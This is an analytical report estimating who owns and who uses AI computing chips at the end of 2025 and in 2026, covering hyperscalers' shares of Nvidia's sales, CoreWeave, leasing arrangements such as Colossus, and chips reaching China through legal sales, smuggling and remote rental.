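A vendor's sales total does not show who bought the chips. Custom chips are easy to assign because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of theirs through 2025. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because it has many customers and sells to a large share of them through server makers. Researchers divide its sales among buyers using the company's comments, analysts' estimates and the buyers' accounts. By these estimates, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of tracked computing power at the end of 2025. But owners rent out many of their chips, and the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the capacity running at that time.

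### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Nvidia said several times in 2024 and 2025 that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that she meant the top five. This second figure includes Meta, which buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre output, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen even though the two figures are similar.

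Even Nvidia has to estimate these shares. When a server maker buys the chips, Nvidia infers the final customer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split Nvidia's sales between companies. Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. Omdia's chip counts for 2024 rank the companies in the same order, with 485,000 chips for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. Epoch AI averages the two sources, then divides by 0.88, the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue that year, to get each company's share of data-centre revenue. Meta's average of 9.5%, for example, becomes about 11%. Epoch AI then adjusts the shares for 2025.

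| Company | Share of Nvidia data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | – |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | Growth in capital spending |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | Nvidia's comments on cloud providers |
| Google | 8% | 9% | Nvidia's comments on cloud providers |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | Growth in capital spending |

Capital spending is a useful check on Meta's share of Nvidia's sales because Meta relies mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $193.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026. If Meta accounted for 11% of that, its purchases would be $21 billion, or 30% of the $72 billion it invested in 2025. Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would then have fallen since 2024, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI data centres. At 13%, the purchases come to $25 billion, or 35% of Meta's investment. This supports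 a share above 11% but can't distinguish 13% from 14%. The check is less useful for Google, which also builds data centres for TPUs, and Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

Oracle has had little analyst coverage. Its capital spending was about half of Meta's, which suggests a share of about 6%. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its budget on equipment.

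### Nvidia's own split, and why it doesn't settle the matter

Since May 2026, Nvidia has published dollar figures for two groups of data-centre customers. The hyperscale group covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and the other covers AI clouds, industry and enterprises. The table combines Nvidia's restated figures with the October results from secwatch.observer.

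| Period | Data-centre revenue | Hyperscale revenue | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year to January 2025 | $115.2 billion | $59.9 billion | 52% |
| Fiscal year to January 2026 | $193.7 billion | $123.8 billion | 64% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $43.1 billion | 57% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $48.7 billion | 55% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $60.1 billion | 56% |

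Epoch AI's five shares add up to somewhat over 55% for 2025, less than Nvidia's 64%. Part of the difference comes from a change in Nvidia's categories. CIO Dive reported hyperscale revenue of $38 billion for the quarter to April 2026, half the total. Three months later Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed, and the figure for the same quarter rose to $43.1 billion.

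Benzinga (2026) reports that the analyst Gene Munster connects the change to SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. But he estimated that SpaceX accounted for only about 3% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, or $2.4 billion, about half of the roughly $5 billion that moved. Nvidia has not named the company.

The restated figures also conflict with what Nvidia said at the time. They put the hyperscale share at 68% for the quarter to January 2026, while Nvidia had put it at slightly over 50%, a difference of about $10 billion. Either the reclassified company halved its purchases in the next quarter, or the new group was broader than the top five from the start. Either way, 64% is better read as an upper limit on the five hyperscalers' share than as a replacement for Epoch AI's estimate.

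### Correcting for discounts

Revenue shares slightly understate how many chips hyperscalers get, because they pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller clouds do. Suppose hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d, and everyone else pays the full price. The average price is then:

average price = full price × [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)] = full price × (1 − h×d)

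Hyperscalers actually pay the full price × (1 − d). Dividing their spending by the average price therefore gives too few chips, and the correction is the ratio of the two prices:

correction = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

For a market share of 50%:

- 5% discount: (1 − 0.025) ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- 10% discount: (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

Suppose Nvidia sells 4 million chips in a year, excluding those made for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy. A company with 13% of the revenue would get 520,000 chips at the average price, or between 534,000 and 549,000 after correcting for the discount. An error of one percentage point in the company's revenue share would change the count by 40,000, so the share matters more than the discount.

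Strictly, h is a share of chips, but Nvidia reports shares of revenue. Using a revenue share of 50% lowers the larger correction only from 1.056 to 1.053.

### CoreWeave: from megawatts to chips

CoreWeave is the largest of the AI-focused clouds, or neoclouds. It publishes its power capacity, so researchers can estimate how many chips it has without knowing its share of Nvidia's revenue.

At the end of 2023, CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity. A year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. If it retired none in between, it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

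290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all the new chips were H100s and H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each, and servers and networking used the rest.

For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts. Its capacity grew by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters, or 490 in total. The number of chips this could power depends on the model:

| If every new chip were | Watts per chip, with other equipment | Chips powered by 490 megawatts |
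|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 | 333,000 |
| B200 | 2,080 | 236,000 |
| B300 | 2,258 | 217,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay, which shrank from about three months to five weeks during the year. These assumptions give 247,000 new chips and a running total of about 497,000, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

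CoreWeave also held chips for data-centre space that would open in early 2026. Including them brings the total to about 520,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 507,000 to 534,000, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts this waiting stock at 79,000 GPUs, but that figure is probably in H100e, because 79,000 GPUs would be too many for the total. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave had bought chips for about 40% of the 145 to 200 megawatts due in the first quarter. That 40% could run only about 32,000 Blackwell chips, equal to some 75,000 to 80,000 H100e.

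The revenue check assumes that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers rent them 80% of the time. On those assumptions CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and it actually earned $5.1 billion. However, the 250,000 chips it already had account for most of the predicted revenue:

250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = $3.5 billion

Only the other $1.4 billion depends on the estimate for 2025. If CoreWeave had added 20% fewer chips, the prediction would still have been about $4.6 billion, within 10% of the true figure. The check would expose a large error, but it is weak evidence that the narrow interval is justified. That interval leaves out uncertainty about the mix of chips, and a buyer that favoured Blackwell more than other customers did would have fewer chips but more computing power than the assumed mix implies.

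### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

The five hyperscalers' share of tracked computing power rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, with nearly 4 million of that from TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, which leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips.

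About a fifth of Meta's computing power comes from AMD chips, for which there is less evidence than for Nvidia chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI considers these shares high for two buyers, and for 2025 it assumes Meta's share was between 30% and 60%.

Earlier releases of the same project gave lower figures for the hyperscalers because they double-counted Oracle's Nvidia chips. One Epoch AI post said the hyperscalers controlled about two-thirds of the world's computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI calculates the chips held by "Other" owners by subtracting the named companies' chips from the total, but it had not properly subtracted Oracle's, so they appeared under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e until Epoch AI (2026) corrected it on 15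 April.

The error is about the right size to explain the change in the five companies' share. Their holdings of about 14.2 million H100e are 71% of a 20 million total, but only 68% of 21 million. Someone comparing releases without knowing about the correction could mistake the change for a sudden increase in concentration.

### Owners are often not the users

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Such arrangements are common. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that hyperscalers lease just over 40% of their capacity across data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI attributes rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its ownership data.

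The table shows five leading developers' computing use at the end of 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), except the one for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which comes from Epoch AI's fuller documentation. The announcement's figure for xAI was 615,000.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
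| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Capacity of its data centres |

The figure for OpenAI is among the better supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into computing power using Nvidia's mix of chips. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is very close to the first.

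The figure for Anthropic depends on a rival's estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its Trainiums and TPUs.

DeepMind's total is much more of a guess. Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% of it was running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and business use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall:

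4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's capacity. Adding the computing that runs Gemini could easily push DeepMind's share above 46%. Meta's figure has a similar weakness, because the company does not disclose how much of its computing goes to selecting posts and advertisements and how much goes to its AI laboratory.

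The definitions also favour Anthropic slightly. Its total includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to sell access to its models, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's total probably excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft, and including them could raise it by up to 25%.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide if chips took one quarter to install, which puts the five developers' share at 38%. If they took two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the share would be closer to half. The remaining chips ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and many other workloads.

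These rankings are a year old. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

### Colossus, from owner-user to landlord

Until 2026, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. Nearly all of them were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, or about 278,000 H100e. Together they provided about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers this figure relatively reliable because it rests largely on SpaceX's disclosures.

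By September 2026, the two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e, but SpaceX had begun renting out some of that capacity. Anthropic agreed in May to take all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. That left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, before subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month starting in October. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has also become a large tenant. A researcher who equated ownership with use would now misjudge how much computing power each of the three companies uses.

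### Chips without a known owner

Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, more than 3 million H100e, belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. Smaller neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may hold most of it. Other owners include research laboratories and companies that buy their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

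Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support to strengthen their own countries' AI. But companies own most of these projects, and many of the owners are neoclouds, so adding the sovereign share to an estimate for neoclouds would count some chips twice.

This unassigned group is becoming more important. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI clouds, industry and enterprises nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, reaching $47.5 billion. These customers include CoreWeave, but most of the others publish much less about their chips.

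The ownership totals exclude unsold stock. Nvidia had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales. But companies value inventory at cost, and Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so finished goods that cost $21 billion could sell for up to four times as much. An unknown part of the inventory is components and unfinished chips, so the dollar figure cannot be converted into a reliable chip count.

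The totals include chips in transit, often under their eventual owner. If delivery and installation take one quarter, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. That is slightly more than all of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI counts most hyperscalers' chips when the vendor books the sale but counts xAI's mainly when they start running, so its estimate of xAI's share of ownership is probably somewhat too low.

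## Working out where the chips are, and what reaches China

A chip can be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. For example, a Singaporean company can own chips in Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses. Estimates of "China's chips" at the start of 2026 therefore range from about 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e), counting only chips that Chinese companies made or legally bought, to 2.8 million, including smuggled chips and those they rented abroad. The evidence for 2026 also conflicts. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in six months, a third of the market, but Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share there fell to zero.

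### Four meanings of a country's chips

A chip can belong to a country in four senses:

- Billed there: the vendor's invoice goes to a company in that country.
- Located there: the chip is in a data centre in that country.
- Owned from there: the owner, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in that country.
- Used from there: a company based in that country runs its work on the chip, wherever the chip is.

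Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). A Megaspeed chip in Malaysia can therefore have an owner in Singapore and a user in China. Megaspeed's own nationality is also debatable. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office were told that most of its directors were based in China.

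Researchers usually rely on vendors' accounts for billing and customs statistics for location. They make mistakes when they substitute one kind of evidence for another. Epoch AI, for example, assigns every chip that Nvidia designed for China to Chinese owners, but notes that Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the chip's last quarter on sale. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is 38,000 to 50,000 chips. The error is small in computing power, because an H20 is only 0.15 H100e.

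Combining the four measures can also count chips twice. A smuggled chip is already in Nvidia's sales total, usually under a buyer in another country, so anyone who adds it to China's total must subtract it from where it was first counted.

### What IDC counted

Reuters reported IDC's findings after seeing a copy of the report in October 2026. According to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), IDC put shipments to China in the first half of the year at 2.008 million AI chips. AdValorem is an investment firm's website and not a strong source, but the total is consistent with the better-reported figures of 678,000 Nvidia chips and a 34% Nvidia share, which imply about 2 million chips overall.

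Huawei shipped 572,000 chips. TechNode reports that Alibaba's T-Head followed with 7% of the market, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Cambricon's share works out to about 100,000 chips. That is nearly as many as it sold in all of 2025, but only 40% of the pace needed to reach its reported target of 500,000 for the year.

IDC also divides the market into 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million other AI accelerators. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same figure for other accelerators. Subtracting Nvidia's chips from the GPU total leaves about 313,000 from other vendors. That is surprisingly many, because four Chinese GPU makers (Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren) had shipped only about 115,000 chips in total by mid-2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Either these companies and Hygon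 grew very fast, AMD sold many chips in China, or IDC counts cheaper products that other researchers ignore.

### Licences are not deliveries

US licence records seem the obvious way to check the Nvidia figure. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information that the government normally protects. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

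The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, nearly the same months as IDC's count. But BIS's tables, dated 11 May, label them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They cover advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes names buyers for 572,000 of them:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
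|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

So many of the figures are identical round numbers that they look more like upper limits than orders. More than half of the chips in this table are AMD's, so the total would be a poor estimate of Nvidia's sales even if every chip had shipped.

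Few of the Nvidia chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite having some licences. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that Beijing also requires companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that comply with US rules.

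The approvals still indicate how many chips could reach China. At one H100e each, 880,000 chips would provide nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips China had legally bought from foreign vendors by early 2026. ChinaTalk puts that total at 460,000 H100e.

### Reconciling 95%, 34% and zero

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huang told the Associated Press Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the export controls. He did not define the market for that figure or for his claim that the share is now zero. If he meant the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese customers, zero is nearly right. Even 40,000 H200s would be 2% of IDC's total.

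IDC has not said which products make up the other 638,000 or so Nvidia chips, but its figure for the previous year is a clue. A 44% fall to 678,000 means that IDC counted about 1.21 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's main legal product in China at the time was the H20. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban in April 2025. Analysts put 2024 sales at about a million, which leaves about 500,000 for the part of 2025 before the ban.

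Smuggled chips may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or 140,000 per half-year on average. The table assumes the same rate for 2026.

| Nvidia chips | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's count | 1,210,000 | 678,000 |
| Legal sales of H20s or H200s | about 500,000 | at most 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 140,000 | 140,000 |
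| Unexplained | about 570,000 | about 500,000 |

About half a million chips are unexplained in both years, although legal sales of Nvidia's main chips for China almost disappeared in between. The simplest explanation, inferred from rough numbers, is that IDC also counts lower-grade data-centre cards, which Epoch AI leaves out of its sales data, and that Chinese companies kept buying them. Server makers may also have delivered chips in 2026 that they had received much earlier, or smuggling may be larger than Epoch AI thinks. But even at the top of Epoch AI's interval for 2025, smuggling would supply only about 375,000 chips per half-year, leaving more than 260,000 unexplained in 2026.

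Bernstein seems to define the market more narrowly than IDC. According to ABC News, Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026. Bernstein put Huawei's 2025 output at 700,000 chips, so equal shares would mean that Nvidia supplied about 700,000 too. IDC counted far more Nvidia chips than that in the first six months alone. Unless Bernstein measures share by revenue, it must be leaving out many of the Nvidia chips that IDC includes.

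### The same chips in computing power

The table converts IDC's counts to H100e. The conversion rates for the smaller Chinese vendors come from ChinaTalk's unit and H100e totals for chips those vendors had already sold, so the rates will be too low if newer models are faster. Huawei's range runs from an Ascend 950 to a 910C.

| Vendor | Chips, first half of 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
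| Nvidia | 678,000 | 0.15 (H20) to 2.5 (B200) | 100,000–1,700,000 |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.5–0.77 | 290,000–440,000 |
| T-Head | about 141,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 |
| Kunlunxin | about 80,000 | 0.13 | 10,000 |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 0.17 | 10,000 |
| Others | about 377,000 | unknown | unknown |

The next four Chinese vendors together shipped two-thirds as many chips as Huawei but had less than a quarter of its computing power, even at the low end of Huawei's range.

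Nvidia's range is too wide to be useful, but the chips identified above narrow it a little. The 40,000 H200s count as 40,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply about 1.7 H100e per smuggled chip, so the 140,000 smuggled chips would add about 240,000 H100e. The total is then about 280,000 H100e, slightly below the bottom of Huawei's range. This excludes the half million chips of unknown type, which would add only 75,000 H100e if they were all H20s. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in units is therefore a poor guide to which company supplied more computing power to China in 2026, and much of the computing power from Nvidia's chips probably arrived without the company's approval.

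### How much computing power smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of what was then in China. Epoch AI based it on two estimates, one from chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other from the market for banned chips inside China.

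The first estimate starts with a list of cases from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they allege the diversion or disappearance of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for cases that nobody has discovered, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25%. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.)

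A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this detection rate. Suppose that 75% of the chips in the largest case, Supermicro, reached China, along with half of those in the second largest, Megaspeed. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median allowance for inaccurate reporting, 80%, cuts that to 153,000, and dividing by the detection rate gives:

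- 80% detected: 190,000 H100e
- 25% detected: 610,000 H100e
- 10% detected: 1.5 million H100e

These results nearly match Epoch AI's full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost the whole range therefore comes from one assumption, the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where studies suggest rates of 25% and 33%. The rate for chip smuggling could easily be different. Epoch AI assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because a single arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments.

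The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists found dozens of sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Annual sales per seller range from about 200 to 12,000 chips, with a higher ceiling while the H20 was banned. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales the total up to include the rest. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

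Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, which narrows the interval. The narrower interval is reasonable only to the extent that the simulations' errors are independent, but both draw on several of the same cases.

Two earlier estimates are similar. The first came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which announced it in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). The table gives medians and 90% intervals as Epoch AI reports them.

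| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI modelled its seller calculation on the same work. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Such estimates are also unstable. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

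### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that about $2.5 billion worth went to a Southeast Asian company, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), half of them B200s. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. At the same prices, that is about 16,000 chips. Other passages suggest that prosecutors believe most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion worth did. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

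Thailand's limited data-centre power supports the prosecutors' view. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as a Bangkok firm called OBON and notes that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible, since 80,000 chips split evenly between Hoppers and B200s would draw about 140 megawatts at the power per chip derived from CoreWeave's disclosures. A little-known company would have needed a large share of the country's capacity to use them there.

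The Megaspeed evidence is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Epoch AI listed the missing 50,000 as equivalent to 111,000 H100s, though its model includes the possibility that none went to China.

Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right and the case is removed from the simplified calculation above, the central result falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's interval.

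After Epoch AI's estimate, *The Information* reported a larger allegation, according to Grunewald. It said a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and nobody has established how much of the total overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases, but the implied price of about $31,000 per chip is realistic. If the allegation is true and mostly separate from the known cases, Epoch AI's list captured well under half of the smuggling journalists have now reported.

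### Trade statistics and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate

SemiAnalysis gives the highest total. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They compare the GPUs leaving manufacturing countries with the data centres and installed chips reported outside China, and find far more of the former. Most of the underlying data is available only to subscribers, and the public article does not say whether the figure includes the rest of the server. The answer makes a large difference:

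| What the 1.5 gigawatts cover | If every chip is an H100 | If every chip is a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.1 million chips, 2.1 million H100e | 1.25 million chips, 3.1 million H100e |
| Chips, servers and networking | 1.0 million chips, 1.0 million H100e | 720,000 chips, 1.8 million H100e |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the estimate to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs. That works out to one kilowatt per GPU, which is within the range for chips only. The lower row overlaps with Epoch AI's interval, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. With servers and networking included, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 would be roughly 0.8 gigawatts. The two estimates are compatible if smugglers brought in about as much in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined.

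Public customs data make a large increase believable. Nanos and colleagues note that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation: China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which Chinese companies may buy freely.

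Server prices are better evidence than the gap itself. In 2026, the average value of the servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data rose to between $350,000 and $450,000, which is typical of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far above the price of an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, or about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. However, they say only that many of these shipments, not all, went directly to China, and legally imported H200s could account for perhaps $1 billion of the trade.

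Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds a smaller gap in earlier data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate and would make Malaysia an important route but far from the only one. Here too, some servers may have passed through a third country, which Malaysia would then have recorded as the destination.

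### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. As of early November 2026, this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e in early 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation adds up known and suspected projects. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Others include Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and data centres in Europe, America and the rest of Asia. The number of chips is known for a few projects, such as those of the start-up INF Tech. For most, ChinaTalk guessed a range from tender documents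 and press reports. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects, and it describes the result as extremely uncertain.

Adding ChinaTalk's other estimates shows how much the result depends on which chips count as China's. The worldwide total used here is Epoch AI's figure for sales by the major chip designers, 20 million H100e.

| Chips counted as China's | H100e | Share of world total |
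|---|---|---|
| Legally imported (460,000) or made in China (904,000) | 1.4 million | 7% |
| All chips located in China, including 452,000 smuggled | 1.8 million | 9% |
| All chips used from China, including 1.03 million abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The number of chips with owners in China is at least as uncertain as the number used from China. It includes most of the 1.8 million plus whatever chips Chinese companies own abroad, and there is no good estimate of those.

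Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the last total. Grunewald likewise concludes that they probably provide almost half of China's computing power. Errors in the two categories can partly cancel out. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips turn out to be in Southeast Asia and rented to Alibaba, they move from the smuggled total to the rented one, and the amount used from China stays the same.

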